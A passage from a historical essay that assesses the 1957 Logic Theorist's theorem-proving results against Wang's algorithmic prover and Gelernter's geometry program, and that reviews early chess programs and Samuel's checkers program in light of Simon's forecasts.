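The 76% in the first row is close to the 73% of 1957, and the proofs were of similar length, averaging 1.7 steps by the same count. O'Rorke used different search limits from the original ones and a larger set of theorems, so the close match is partly luck. But the effect of the earlier theorems is too big to be an accident of the set-up. Without them, the program proved fewer than a third as many theorems in the short search and fewer than half as many in the long one.

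The 73% is therefore best read as the proportion of theorems the program could prove when given everything earlier in the chapter. This was respectable for a 1957 computer, but it is much easier than developing the chapter from its axioms, because Whitehead and Russell had already chosen the intermediate results and put them in a helpful order.

Supplying theorems helps partly by saving the program work. If a proof from the axioms takes five steps and someone supplies the result of the first three, the program has only two left to find. The supplied theorems also get around the program's inability to branch, because a single chain is enough once someone else has proved the step that would have required a branch.

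Theorem 2.13 is a good example. The next theorem in the book, 2.14, is ¬¬p → p, which abbreviates ¬¬¬p ∨ p. This is 2.13 with its two sides exchanged, so axiom 1.4 gives either theorem from the other. If the program could have proved 2.14 without help, it could also have proved 2.13 by detachment, but it couldn't prove 2.13. It had to be given 2.13 before it had any chance of proving 2.14. The proof of 2.17 above, one of the most complicated in the rebuilt version, ends by using 2.14, so it depends on 2.13, which the program could never have proved.

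One defence of the rule is that a student working through a textbook may use an earlier theorem without having proved it, and O'Rorke compares this to learning from a teacher. The rule would be a poor one for exploring new mathematics, where an unproved statement on the list may be false. O'Rorke also planned runs with the theorems in reversed and shuffled order, to find out how much the program's performance depended on the book's order, but had not finished them when the paper came out.

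### When a longer list got in the way

More theorems in memory also meant more to search. Newell, Shaw and Simon tested this by giving the program theorem 2.48 with a long list of theorems and again with a short one. Theorem 2.48, ¬(p ∨ q) → (p ∨ ¬q), follows by chaining from theorem 2.46, ¬(p ∨ q) → ¬q, and axiom 1.3, which gives ¬q → (p ∨ ¬q). Once the program has those two, other theorems can only add matches to attempt and subproblems to store. But the program can't identify the two in advance, and an experimenter would need to have the proof already to do so.

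O'Rorke measured this extra search across the whole set. For theorems the program failed to prove, the number of new subproblems it generated from each subproblem it worked on rose roughly in line with the number of theorems it had stored. When the program had only the axioms, that number stayed low and nearly constant.

Some of the stored theorems added to the searching without helping the program find proofs. If the program gets a theorem by substitution in an earlier one, then anything it can get by substitution in the new theorem it can also get from the earlier one. When O'Rorke left such theorems off the list, the program found exactly the same proofs with much less searching. In the 1957 series, at least 17 of the theorems that Newell, Shaw and Simon added to the list were of this kind.

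The length of the list of available theorems also affects how impressive a proof looks. The longest proof the original program found took four steps, for theorem 2.27, which is p → ((p → q) → q). With the whole chapter available, 2.27 is trivial, since theorem 2.26 is the same statement with the first "implies" written out as "not p or". No proof in the main series had more than three steps, so the four-step proof came from a different run, almost certainly one in which the program didn't have 2.26. It is better evidence of the program's ability to search than most of the 38 proofs, because the program had to find more of the steps itself.

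### The British Museum comparison

To show what the heuristics achieved, Newell, Shaw and Simon compared the Logic Theorist with the British Museum algorithm, which uses no heuristics. It generates every possible proof, starting with the shortest, and checks whether each one ends in the desired theorem. Unlike the Logic Theorist, it is certain to find a proof if one exists. They named it after the idea that monkeys at typewriters would eventually produce all the books in the British Museum.

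They worked out what the algorithm would produce at the start.

| Expressions generated | Chapter 2 theorems among them |
|---|---|
| 42 | 2.01 |
| 115 | 2.02, 2.03 and 2.04 as well |
| 246 | 2.05 as well |
| About 1,000 | 2.07 as well |

Newell, Shaw and Simon estimated that, at speeds like the Logic Theorist's, the algorithm would take about 16 minutes to generate the first 250 expressions. These included five of the chapter's theorems, which is a reasonable rate. But the other theorems need detachment or more complicated substitutions, and there was no reason to expect them early in the list. Their best guess was that the algorithm might have to generate a hundred million expressions to reach all the theorems in the chapter.

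The running time would grow even faster than the list of expressions. Once the algorithm uses detachment, it can produce the same expression in several ways, so it has to compare each new expression with all the earlier ones. A hundred million expressions make about 5 quadrillion pairs. Even at a thousandth of a second per comparison, enough time for only 15 JOHNNIAC operations, comparing them all would take about 160,000 years. Newell, Shaw and Simon put the total at hundreds of thousands of years.

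The figure is a rough extrapolation from a guess, but even if it were wrong by a factor of a thousand, blind generation would still be hopeless and the Logic Theorist's method would still be much better.

It is harder to say how much better the Logic Theorist was than the British Museum algorithm, because the algorithm started from the five axioms, while the Logic Theorist also had up to 51 earlier theorems. O'Rorke's runs of a rebuilt Logic Theorist from the axioms alone allow a fairer comparison. The rebuilt program still proved 22 theorems while working on no more than 15 subproblems for each, so a good deal of the improvement came from working backward and matching.

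A bigger objection is that hardly anybody would prove these theorems by exhaustive generation, because the sentential calculus has a far better algorithm, the truth table. It tries every combination of "true" and "false" for the letters in a statement, and the statement is a theorem if it comes out true every time. Theorem 2.13, p ∨ ¬¬¬p, has one letter, so its table has two rows. The theorem is true in the first row because p is true, and in the second because ¬¬¬p is true. No theorem in chapter 2 has more than four letters, so sixteen rows are always enough. O'Rorke used a truth-table program to check that all 92 problems had been copied correctly.

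Newell, Shaw and Simon wanted proofs from *Principia*'s axioms, and a truth table shows only that a statement is a theorem. However, the logician Emil Post had shown in 1921 how to construct such a proof mechanically for any statement that passes the truth-table test. Computers could also use other proof systems that suited them better. Hao Wang's *Toward Mechanical Mathematics* (1960) reported an algorithmic program that proved 220 theorems of this kind in three minutes, on the faster IBM 704.

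The comparison with the British Museum algorithm therefore shows only that heuristics can make an otherwise impossible search feasible. Since that algorithm was the worst one available, beating it does not establish that heuristics were the best way to prove these theorems.

### Growth and the plateau

Newell, Shaw and Simon concluded from the figures on effort that the search grew roughly exponentially with the depth of the proof. One would expect this because the number of possibilities multiplies at each step, as in chess, and the basic program had to get through most of the shallower subproblems before it could find a longer proof.

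Exponential growth in effort limits how much a faster computer helps. The estimated million primitives for each of the remaining theorems is about eleven times the effort for theorem 2.17. If every additional step required eleven times as much effort, a computer ten times as fast would get slightly less than one step further in the same time, and one a thousand times as fast would get about three steps further.

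The evidence for exactly how effort grew with proof length was thin. The main series had proofs of only three lengths, and only two proofs of the greatest length. It also left out the hardest cases, because a three-step proof that would have taken more than the allotted time was counted as a failure and excluded from the three-step average. The true growth may therefore have been steeper than the successful proofs suggest. It is safe to say that effort rose quickly with length, and "roughly exponentially" is a reasonable guess, supported by the way the program worked.

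Newell, Shaw and Simon's second, more original conclusion was that a good set of heuristics solves some problems quickly and then reaches a plateau, a level of difficulty beyond which more effort brings very few additional solutions, and that getting past it requires different heuristics. About half of the 38 theorems the Logic Theorist proved took less than a minute each, and only a few took more than a quarter of an hour. Newell, Shaw and Simon estimated that raising the total to 50 would have taken another hundred hours.

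Making the existing heuristics more efficient doesn't remove a plateau of this kind. Newell, Shaw and Simon ran the program with and without the similarity test, its quick check before matching. The test ruled out about nine-tenths of the theorems in memory. But if the number of subproblems multiplies at every step, even a tenfold saving on each one lets the program search only about one step further.

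O'Rorke's experiments offer an independent check on the plateau that Newell, Shaw and Simon described. When O'Rorke raised the limit from 15 subproblems to 200, the version with all the earlier theorems went from 71 proofs to 84. Its results leveled off less sharply than theirs, although only 21 theorems remained unproved at the lower limit.

A third version of O'Rorke's program worked out the most general statement that each proof it found would establish, and stored that statement. For example, theorem 2.47 is ¬(p ∨ q) → (¬p ∨ q), but its proof still works if the last letter is replaced by a different one. The program therefore stored ¬(A ∨ B) → (¬A ∨ C), and theorem 2.49, ¬(p ∨ q) → (¬p ∨ ¬q), then followed by substitution alone. With 15 subproblems allowed and no restriction to implications, this version proved 74 theorems and the ordinary one proved 71. The advantage disappeared with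 200 subproblems allowed, when both proved the same 84.

The plateau implies that fulfilling the 1957 forecasts would depend on people inventing new heuristics, which is much harder to predict than computer speed.

### Running the old code again

Stefferud's 1963 rewrite of the program proved 16 of 23 theorems in Shrager's recent runs, including 2.13, which the original could not prove. It probably succeeded on 2.13 because Stefferud had added a method for making replacements inside an expression. If ¬¬¬p can replace ¬p inside a larger expression, theorem 2.13 follows directly from p ∨ ¬p.

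Shrager's score of 70% is close to the original 73%, and Shrager calls the results historically consistent with it, but the two tests were different. Shrager's list included seven theorems from chapters 3 and 4 and left out many from chapter 2. The program proved 13 of the list's 16 chapter 2 theorems and three of the seven later ones. It added theorems to its own list after proving them, and it stopped starting new subproblems on a theorem after 20,000 cycles of the simulated machine.

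Two of the seven failures are strange because neither theorem needs a deep search. The program failed to prove 2.14, although it had just proved 2.13 and needed only to exchange the two sides. It also failed on 2.21, ¬p → (p → q). It had already proved 2.2, p → (p ∨ q), and substituting ¬p for p there gives ¬p → (¬p ∨ q), which is 2.21 in other notation. A heuristic may have rejected the right theorem, or the code or the simulated machine may contain a mistake. If heuristics were responsible, some of the 14 failures in 1957 may also have had little to do with depth, and the estimate of a million primitives each would be wrong for those.

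David Moews has written a Python interpreter for the notation of the 1956 paper, and it runs the version of the program that people had carried out by hand from index cards. That specification is a little over 400 lines long, while the 1963 program has nearly 3,000. Much of the difference consists of details that Shaw had to spell out for the machine.

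## How much the logic proofs said about new mathematics

The Logic Theorist proved only theorems that had been in print for more than forty years, but Simon's forecast was about an important new theorem. People who retell the program's story often treat four achievements of quite different difficulty as one.

| Achievement | What people give the program | What the Logic Theorist had done |
|---|---|---|
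| Proving a known theorem | A statement with a published proof | 38 of the 52 theorems in the main series |
| Finding a new proof | The same, but the program's proof differs from the published one | One well-known case, theorem 2.85 |
| Proving a new theorem | A statement that nobody has proved | Nothing of any interest |
| Choosing a theorem worth proving | A subject, with no particular statement | Nothing, as it had no method for this |

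Some of the subproblems the program proved had probably never appeared in print, but only because nobody would have bothered to publish them. To fulfil the forecast, a program had to prove a theorem that was both new and worth choosing. The Logic Theorist's only claim to any kind of novelty is therefore its proof of 2.85.

### The new proof of theorem 2.85

Theorem 2.85 is ((p ∨ q) → (p ∨ r)) → (p ∨ (q → r)). In words, if "p or q" implies "p or r", then either p is true or q implies r. Whitehead and Russell proved it in six steps using three earlier theorems, according to *Has Principia Mathematica been formally verified?*, a message to a mailing list for logicians (Pratt, 2011).

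The machine's own proof is surprisingly hard to find. Pratt, a computer scientist at Stanford, asked a mailing list whether anyone knew it, and writers who retell the story usually praise the proof without printing it. But a short proof is possible with the program's methods.

1. Backward chaining. Axiom 1.5 gives (¬q ∨ (p ∨ r)) → (p ∨ (¬q ∨ r)), which is the same as (q → (p ∨ r)) → (p ∨ (q → r)). It remains to prove ((p ∨ q) → (p ∨ r)) → (q → (p ∨ r)).
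2. Detachment. Theorem 2.06 is (A → B) → ((B → C) → (A → C)). With q for A, p ∨ q for B and p ∨ r for C, its right side is the statement still to prove. It remains to prove q → (p ∨ q).
3. Substitution. This is axiom 1.3.

The JOHNNIAC may have printed this proof or a different one. The similarity test might well have rejected theorem 2.06, because single letters in it have to be replaced with longer expressions.

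Simon's letters to Russell give the best evidence of when the program found its proof. The Russell Archives' catalogue of Russell's correspondence dates the earlier letter to 2 October 1956 and lists the paper on the program's design as its enclosure (*BRACERS Record Detail for 3085*, 2014). It dates the later letter to 9 September 1957 and lists the two papers from the Los Angeles conference as enclosures (*BRACERS Record Detail for 80426*, 2011).

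Simon reports the new proof in the 1957 letter. In an extract reprinted in Portal Site for Russellian in Japan's *プリンキピア・マテマティカ 対 コンピュータ*, he says the machine had created "a beautifully simple proof to replace a far more complex one" in less than five minutes. The running time implies that the proof came from a machine run, not from one of the hand simulations of 1956. Lewis's *Problem-Solving*, a review of Simon's autobiography, also credits the proof to the JOHNNIAC, and Shrager credits it to the JOHNNIAC's 1957 runs, when the program was written in IPL-II. The extract doesn't give the theorem's number, which comes from later accounts.

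Five minutes, or about 10,000 primitives, was quick compared with the 89,000 primitives that the three-step proof of theorem 2.17 had taken. Simon may explain why in the same letter. Just before the new proof, he mentions "rather striking" improvements in problem-solving ability, then jokes that the paper shows the learned man and the wise man are not always the same person. This sounds like the experiment with theorem 2.48, in which keeping more theorems in memory led to more searching. If the proof of 2.85 also came from a run with a short list of theorems, an experimenter had removed much of the search beforehand. This is a guess, because the extract has gaps at this point.

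### Russell and the journal

Lewis reports that Russell, answering the 1956 letter, was delighted that *Principia* could now be done by machine. *BRACERS Record Detail for 3086* (2004) quotes him as "quite willing to believe" that everything in deductive logic could be done the same way. On 21 September 1957 he replied to the news of the better proof, delighted by the machine's superiority "to Whitehead and me". Simon had wondered whether schoolboys should hear of it, and Russell agreed that they could hardly be expected to learn sums once they knew that machines did them better.

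Shrager repeats the standard version, that Russell "responded with delight". Lewis finds both replies slightly sardonic, which is probably right, and thinks Simon missed it. Either way, Russell was politely answering a letter, and he didn't comment on the steps of the proof or on whether it mattered to logic. Simon gave the Pittsburgh speech less than eight weeks later.

The group also submitted the proof to the *Journal of Symbolic Logic*, which rejected it. *The Logic Theorist and its children* describes the submission as a short article with the program as a co-author, and says the journal was "evidently unwilling" to print a paper written partly by a machine. Pratt found two sources that gave this reason. He also found a different reason on Wikipedia, that a new proof of an elementary theorem was not notable enough, but he couldn't confirm it in the history of AI that Wikipedia cited.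 None of these accounts quotes the editor's letter.

Both reasons may have played a part, but the dullness of the theorem would have been enough by itself, because logicians in 1957 had no use for a neater proof of 2.85. In the journal's September 1957 issue, Andrzej Ehrenfeucht reviewed the 1956 design paper, complained that it lacked precise definitions, and compared the result to "hieroglyphic writing". Pratt thinks the journal could have accepted the proof for its historical importance, since it was the first time a computer program had improved on a published proof, though he adds that this is easier to see in hindsight.

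The new proof supports the forecast only slightly. It shows that the program was not just reproducing Whitehead and Russell's proofs. But the program's order of search favoured short proofs, and Whitehead and Russell were building a system of several hundred theorems and had little reason to look for the shortest proof of each. The program was therefore likely to find a shorter proof than theirs for at least one theorem.

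### A subject with an algorithm

A truth table is enough to show that 2.85 is true, so no search was needed. The theorem has three letters, so the table has eight rows. In the four rows where p is true, "p or (q implies r)" is true, which makes the whole theorem true. In the other four, p is false, so "p or q" reduces to q and "p or r" reduces to r. The theorem then reduces to "if q implies r, then q implies r", which is always true.

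The same procedure works for every formula of the sentential calculus, so the subject is decidable, meaning that an algorithm can determine whether any given formula is a theorem. Long formulas can still be very hard in practice, because each additional letter doubles the size of the table. *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty* (Dean and Naibo, 2024) discusses a previously open question about whole numbers that a program settled in 2016 by working on formulas of this type. The formulas in chapter 2 of *Principia* are tiny by comparison.

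Newell, Shaw and Simon knew about truth tables but wrote that such procedures "do not produce a proof in the meaning of Whitehead and Russell". They added that automatic procedures for producing such proofs would take thousands of years on theorem 2.45.

The answer is correct about truth tables, but the group had chosen to require proofs from *Principia*'s axioms. A truth table would be enough for a mathematician who only wanted to know whether 2.85 holds. The estimate of thousands of years was for the British Museum algorithm, so it did not apply to better algorithms.

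### Wang's program

The logician Hao Wang spent the summer of 1958 at IBM's research laboratory in Poughkeepsie, New York, where he wrote a program for the IBM 704. The program was an algorithm and also produced proofs, though from different rules than the Logic Theorist used. He described it in *Toward Mechanical Mathematics*.

The program works on lines with a divider in the middle, written here as ⇒. A line is valid if it is impossible for everything on the left to be true while everything on the right is false. Lines containing only single letters are easy to check. If the same letter appears on both sides, the line is valid, since the letter can't be both true and false. Otherwise the line is invalid.

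To get down to single letters, the program removes one connective at a time. These are the rules for the connectives in chapter 2.

| Connective | On the left | On the right |
|---|---|---|
| ¬X | Move X to the right | Move X to the left |
| X ∨ Y | Make two lines, one with X and one with Y | Write X, Y |
| X → Y | Make two lines, one with Y on the left and one with X on the right | Move X to the left and keep Y |

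Wherever a rule makes two lines, both must be valid. Theorem 2.45, ¬(p ∨ q) → ¬p, goes like this:

1. ¬(p ∨ q) ⇒ ¬p
2. ⇒ ¬p, p ∨ q
3. p ⇒ p ∨ q
4. p ⇒ p, q. The letter p is on both sides, so the theorem is proved.

The method also disproves false statements. To test (p ∨ q) → p, it splits p ∨ q ⇒ p into the lines p ⇒ p and q ⇒ p. The second line fails when q is true and p is false, and those values are a counterexample to the original statement.

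Theorem 2.85 needs more branches but no more thought. Breaking up the right side gives (p ∨ q) → (p ∨ r), q ⇒ p, r. The remaining "implies" then makes two lines. One is p ∨ r, q ⇒ p, r, which divides again into p, q ⇒ p, r and r, q ⇒ p, r. The other is q ⇒ p, r, p ∨ q, which becomes q ⇒ p, r, p, q. All three final lines have a letter on both sides. (Wang's program always removed the leftmost connective, so it would have taken these steps in another order.)

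The procedure has to stop, because every step removes a connective and a formula contains only finitely many. It also requires no guessing, whereas proving B by detachment requires finding a suitable A, and Wang pointed out that the rule puts no limit on how long or complicated A may be. Jacques Herbrand and Gerhard Gentzen had shown in the 1930s how to do logic without detachment, and Wang adapted their systems to the computer. Even theorem 2.13, p ∨ ¬¬¬p, which the Logic Theorist could never have proved, takes only five lines, because the program removes the "or" and then the three "not"s.

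| Task | Logic Theorist on the JOHNNIAC | Wang's program on the IBM 704 |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem 2.45 | Proved in 12 minutes | Proved in about 3 seconds |
| Theorem 2.31 | Reported failure after 23 minutes | Proved in about 6 seconds |
| First 52 theorems of chapter 2 | Proved 38 | Proved all 52 in under 5 minutes |
| About 220 theorems from chapters 1 to 5 | Not attempted | Proved all of them in about 37 minutes |

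Wang's program spent most of its time reading cards and printing. The calculation took less than 3 minutes for all 220 theorems and less than a quarter of a second for theorem 2.45, so the program was nearly 3,000 times as fast as the Logic Theorist on that theorem. Most of the difference came from better logic, since the 704 was only a few times faster, though IPL probably slowed the Logic Theorist down too. Wang's program also proved each theorem from scratch, so it didn't have to store or search a list of earlier theorems.

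Wang's method also handles some formulas badly. One formula he tried contained thirteen uses of "if and only if", each of which doubled the number of lines, so a complete proof would have run to about 16,000 lines. He estimated that printing it would take five hours. The formula has only three different letters, so a truth table with eight rows would have settled it.

Wang then moved to the next part of *Principia*, the predicate calculus, which adds "all" and "some". No algorithm can decide every formula in it, but Wang found to his surprise that every theorem *Principia* proves there belongs to a part that an algorithm can decide. His 1958 program proved 139 of the 158 theorems in about an hour. By November 1959 an improved version proved all 158 in about four minutes. Simon's speech included no such before-and-after measurement.

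Wang's programs also produced a proof of theorem 13.3 that used only the sentential calculus. Whitehead and Russell had used the predicate calculus to prove this theorem, apparently believing it was necessary. Wang first suspected a mistake in his code, then checked the theorem and found that the result was correct. This discovery is about as significant as the proof of 2.85, and it came from an algorithm with almost no heuristics.

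### The chicken and the butcher's knife

Wang admitted that people would call his comparison unfair, since the two approaches were so different, but he made it because he thought it exposed "a fundamental inadequacy" in the heuristic approach. He wrote that there was no need to kill a chicken with a butcher's knife, and that Newell, Shaw and Simon had failed to kill even the chicken.

His serious complaint was that the group had argued for heuristics by comparing them with a very poor algorithm when good ones were available. He would have saved heuristics for subjects with no efficient algorithm, such as number theory. He also suggested that the plainer word "strategy" would do, since "heuristic" was supposed to mean the art of discovery but often meant only a partial method with no guarantee.

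The defence is that the Logic Theorist was meant to explain human problem solving, not to outperform other theorem provers. Newell and colleagues told psychologists that a theory of problem solving should explain the processes and mechanisms people use to solve problems, and should predict what else happens as they do so. A program that proves theorems by a method no student would use doesn't help with that. *The automation of proof* (Mackenzie, 1995) treats the two aims as separate strands in the subject's history, one trying to simulate human deduction and the other considering any resemblance to it irrelevant. Pratt takes the same view, and says the right criticism of the Logic Theorist would be that people do not reason heuristically, or that they use different heuristics.

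This is a good defence of the Logic Theorist as psychology, but it doesn't support the forecast about mathematics, because an important new theorem would be just as important if a computer found it in an inhuman way. Simon was using one program to support two predictions. Restricting the program to *Principia*'s axioms made sense for the psychology, but it made the program a poor guide to how well computers could prove theorems. Wang's results were stronger evidence for the theorem prediction than the Logic Theorist's, although they came after Simon had made it.

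### Geometry and the diagram

Herbert Gelernter's geometry program, also written at IBM for the 704, was a fairer test of heuristics, because the logician Alfred Tarski's algorithm for elementary geometry was far too slow to be useful. Gelernter's program proved its first theorem in the spring of 1959 and later solved many problems from high-school textbooks and examinations.

The geometry program worked backward from the theorem to subproblems, as the Logic Theorist did, but it also had a diagram, which a person supplied as a set of coordinates. It checked each subproblem against the diagram and tried to prove only those that were true there.

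One of its theorems was that a point on the line bisecting an angle is equally far from the two sides. If B is the corner of the angle, D is the point, and the perpendiculars from D meet the sides at A and C, the program has to prove that AD equals CD. This would follow if AD and CD were matching sides of two congruent triangles, meaning triangles identical in shape and size. There are several ways to pair up the triangles' corners.

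Suppose that in the diagram AB is 4 units long, AD is 3 and BD is 5. Pairing A with D, D with C and B with itself would match AD with DC, as required, but it would also make AB equal to DB. These measure 4 and 5, so the program can discard the attempt without searching for a proof. Pairing A with C, and B and D with themselves, passes the check. The proof is then short because the triangles share the side BD, have right angles at A and C, and have equal angles at B.

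The diagram can only rule statements out, not prove them, since two lengths could be equal in one drawing by accident. A statement that is false in a correct drawing can't follow from the premises, so apart from errors of measurement the program loses nothing by rejecting it. The Logic Theorist's similarity test, in contrast, sometimes rejected the theorem it needed. The Logic Theorist could have used one row of a truth table in the same way as the diagram. When it was trying to prove p → p and arrived at the subproblem p, a row with p false would have ruled that subproblem out at once.

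Geometry also has a famous story about a new proof, though Pappus of Alexandria had found the proof many centuries earlier. It shows that an isosceles triangle, one with two equal sides, has two equal angles. Textbooks usually drew an extra line down the middle, but it is more elegant to notice that the triangle is congruent to its own mirror image. Pratt credits this proof to Gelernter's program and complains that websites credit it to the Logic Theorist. Other accounts trace it to a hand simulation that Marvin Minsky of MIT carried out in 1956, before Gelernter's program existed.

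### What an important theorem would require

Gelernter's program, like the Logic Theorist, proved theorems that people chose for it. Wang tried to automate that choice. His second program built formulas from scratch, tested them, and kept the nontrivial theorems. It tested about 14,000 formulas in an hour and stored about 1,000 theorems.

A program can therefore easily produce new theorems if any theorem will do. One on Wang's sample printout states that if p and p and q are all true, then "p implies p" is true and so is q. The program could recognise a few kinds of trivial theorem, such as one that merely renamed the letters in another, but it let far too many others through. After a few hours there was so much output that Wang did not try to analyse it.

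He suggested some better tests. An expression that keeps turning up in proofs might deserve a name, though he called this test slippery because the proofs printed so far might be an accidental selection. He thought a more stable test was to count a short statement as deep if all its proofs are long. But he thought it much easier to pick out the important theorems in finished mathematics than to recognise one in advance. The question seemed to him to have "a complexity of a different order" in more advanced subjects.

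Even with a person choosing the theorem, the proofs in elementary logic were weak evidence about harder mathematics. They did show that a computer could find a proof of a few steps by working backward, a useful result in 1957. But an important theorem would need a much longer proof, in a subject with no efficient algorithm, and the Logic Theorist had trouble with proofs of three steps. Even Minsky, an enthusiast, described the theorems that machines were proving as "of rather undistinguished character" in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, a survey he finished in 1960.

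Wang too expected machines to prove difficult new theorems in the "not too remote future". He did not think the lack of a general algorithm ruled this out, because the theorems mathematicians care about may be easier than the worst cases. But he expected computers to be useful sooner for filling in the details of proofs that people had already outlined. He also proposed a test that would have been much more informative than proving another chapter of *Principia*. In 1953 Ernst Specker had shown that a system of set theory devised by the philosopher W. V. Quine contradicts the axiom of choice, a standard principle of mathematics. If a program could find that proof unaided, Wang thought, it would be worth using the program to look for a contradiction in Quine's system alone, since nobody knew whether there was one.

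## Games played by other chess and checkers programs by 1958

People could test the chess forecast more directly than the one about theorems, because anyone could play against a chess program and see who won. A game is also a harsher test than a proof, because a chess program has to find a reasonable move thirty or forty times in a row and a single blunder can lose the game, while the Logic Theorist could try a hundred useless subproblems and still succeed if one worked.

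In *Chess-Playing Programs and the Problem of Complexity*, published in October 1958, Newell, Shaw and Simon compared their own chess program with three others and listed only six games for those three. In one game, a person had worked out the program's moves on paper, and in another, the computer played both sides. The other four were between a person and a computer, two of them on a smaller board. The only known win by a computer was against someone who had learned chess a week earlier.

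### Turing's game on paper

The British mathematician Alan Turing designed the earliest of the three programs, which Newell, Shaw and Simon date to 1951. It considered every legal move and every reply, then followed some lines further, chiefly captures, until it reached what Turing called a "dead" position, one with no exchange in progress. This dealt with Shannon's problem of scoring a position halfway through an exchange.

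In the one game listed, a person carried out Turing's rules by hand, and the program lost. Newell, Shaw and Simon call its play aimless and its opponent weak. Paul Stein and Stanislaw Ulam, in an article that *Computers and Automation* (1957) reprinted from *Chess Review*, say the program's "trainer" beat it easily.

Hand simulation is better evidence here than it was for the Logic Theorist. Someone who follows the program's rules correctly makes the same moves a computer would, so the game shows how well the program played, though again not how long a computer would have taken.

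### Three games on a small board

Stein and Ulam, who worked at the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico, wrote a chess program with three colleagues for MANIAC I, a computer that had been important in thermonuclear calculations (Los Alamos National Laboratory, *MANIAC and Los Alamos Chess*, 2023). The chess master Edward Lasker, who introduced their article, called this the first time a computer had played essentially a whole game from general instructions. Earlier programs had solved short checkmate problems or handled simple endings, such as king and rook against king.

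The program examined every legal sequence of four half-moves and judged the resulting positions only on material and mobility. Mobility was the number of squares to which the pieces could legally move. A pawn was worth eight such moves, close to the ten in Shannon's rough formula.

MANIAC performed about 10,000 operations a second, which was too slow for this search on an ordinary board. The group therefore used a six-by-six board and removed the bishops, castling and the pawn's double first move. This roughly halved the number of legal moves in each position, which made a tree of four half-moves about sixteen times smaller. Stein and Ulam give about 10 minutes for a move on the small board and over an hour for one in ordinary chess, though a sixteenfold difference would mean about two hours and forty minutes. *Los Alamos chess game 2 (after P-K3) is solved*, a recent analysis of one of the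 games, gives 12 minutes and about two hours.

MANIAC first played itself. Both sides wasted time, and Black missed a win and lost. The group then adjusted the evaluation to correct some of the worst mistakes.

The second game was against Martin Kruskal of Princeton University, a strong player who started without a queen. Kruskal was about to concede a draw when he thought of a plan to make room for his knight. Soon afterwards, a weak move by MANIAC gave him the idea for a trap. The trap depended on guessing the machine's next move, and he guessed correctly. MANIAC spent 20 minutes on the move that gave up its queen, and Kruskal won in 38 moves.

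MANIAC had started that game with a winning position. After Kruskal's first move, according to *Los Alamos chess game 2 (after P-K3) is solved*, Black can force checkmate in 21 moves. Nobody could have expected MANIAC to find the forced mate, since the proof took several centuries of processor time. But a competent player with an extra queen can win without perfect play.

For the third game, the group taught a laboratory assistant to play. After a week's experience, the assistant lost to MANIAC in 23 moves. Stein and Ulam praised the machine's final attack, but their analysis showed that its sixth move, and probably its fifth, should have lost the game. The assistant hadn't noticed. They called this "a truly shocking weakness".

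MANIAC may have played only three games partly because it was slow. At 10 to 12 minutes a move, its moves in the Kruskal game would have taken six to seven and a half hours, and the machine ran for an average of only about five hours between failures.

Stein and Ulam also mention a Russian program that had apparently played some games on a computer in Moscow. A short article in *Pravda* reported that the program couldn't hold its own against a "good" player, but didn't say how strong that player was.

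### Bernstein's seven moves

Around 1957, Alex Bernstein, an IBM programmer and keen chess player, led the team that wrote what History of Information calls the first complete chess program. It ran on the IBM 704, used the ordinary board, could play either side and followed all the rules, including castling and *en passant* captures.

Bernstein's program kept its search manageable by ignoring most legal moves. In each position, it ran a series of routines that generated moves for particular purposes, such as protecting the king, developing the pieces or attacking the opponent's men. It ran the routines for the most important purposes first and stopped when it had seven moves. It did the same for the replies, down to a depth of four half-moves, then scored the final positions on material, mobility, control of space and the king's safety.

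Seven moves at each of four levels give 7 + 49 + 343 + 2,401 positions, or 2,800. The Computer History Museum's catalogue entry for a 1958 film, *Alex Bernstein plays computer chess on the IBM 704*, gives the same number and states that the computer took eight minutes to examine them. The museum's caption to a photograph from the same year, *IBM programmer Alex Bernstein*, also gives about eight minutes a move.

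That is about six positions a second. At this rate, a full search to the same depth, with thirty legal moves in each position, would end in 810,000 positions and take about a day and a half per move. Considering only seven moves saved this time, but the program could not play or foresee any others.

*The History of Computer Chess Part 4* quotes Bernstein as later saying that the program played "a sort of respectable beginner's game" and occasionally made a remarkably good move. He had played chess since he was nine and admitted in 1958 that he had never lost to it. According to History of Information, the program could defeat an inexperienced opponent, but Newell, Shaw and Simon knew of no game it had won.

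### The 1958 comparison

This is how the three programs compared in Newell, Shaw and Simon's account, with their judgements reworded.

| Program | Computer | Moves searched | Time per move | Games | Standard of play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing | None | All moves, then exchanges until the position was quiet | Minutes, by hand | 1 | Aimless, and lost to a weak player |
| Los Alamos | MANIAC I | All moves, four half-moves deep, on the small board | 12 minutes | 3 | Beat a weak player, and played like a person with about 20 games' experience |
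| Bernstein | IBM 704 | Seven plausible moves, four half-moves deep | 8 minutes | 2 | A passable amateur with blind spots |

The fourth program in the comparison was the group's own, which had not yet played a game.

Newell, Shaw and Simon were judging their rivals' programs, and one to three games are too few to rate a program accurately. But their judgements are no harsher than what Bernstein, Stein and Ulam said about their own work. Their "passable amateur" is, if anything, kinder than Bernstein's "respectable beginner".

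The comparison is much weaker evidence of how fast chess programs were improving. In the last column, the play seems to get better from 1951 to 1957, but no two of these programs had played each other or faced the same opponent, and one was playing a simpler game. Bernstein's program was not an improved version of either of the earlier ones, so the differences partly reflect what each team chose to try.

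### Samuel's checkers program

Checkers, unlike chess, provided before-and-after evidence. Arthur Samuel of IBM worked on a checkers program for years in his spare time. He had a version running on the IBM 701 in 1952, moved it to the 704 in 1954 and completed a version that learned in 1955, which he demonstrated on television on 24 February 1956. The detailed results come from his *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (July 1959), so some of the experiments may be later than Simon's speech.

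The checkers program used a search tree and minimax, like the chess programs. It normally searched at least three half-moves ahead and continued if a capture or exchange was coming, up to a limit of twenty. These longer searches took less computation than their depth suggests, because checkers players must capture when they can, which leaves few legal moves to consider. A move usually took about 30 seconds.

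Lasker played against Samuel's checkers program and described the game in his introduction to Stein and Ulam's article. The computer gave up one man and then two more, and Lasker was about to say something polite to Samuel about the oversight when he noticed that, whatever he did, the computer would win back all three men and end up in a better position. Lasker admitted that he was worse at checkers than at chess, but he had thought he could easily see as far ahead as the computer.

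Samuel tried two ways of making the program improve with practice. In the first, called rote learning, the program stored positions from its games, along with the scores it had worked out for them by looking ahead. For example, it might look three half-moves ahead from a position and store the resulting score. If a three-half-move search in a later game reaches that position at the end of a line, the program can use the stored score instead of a static evaluation. Because that score already takes account of three further half-moves, the program has in effect looked six half-moves ahead along that line while searching only three. If it stores the new score too, it can reach nine in a later game.

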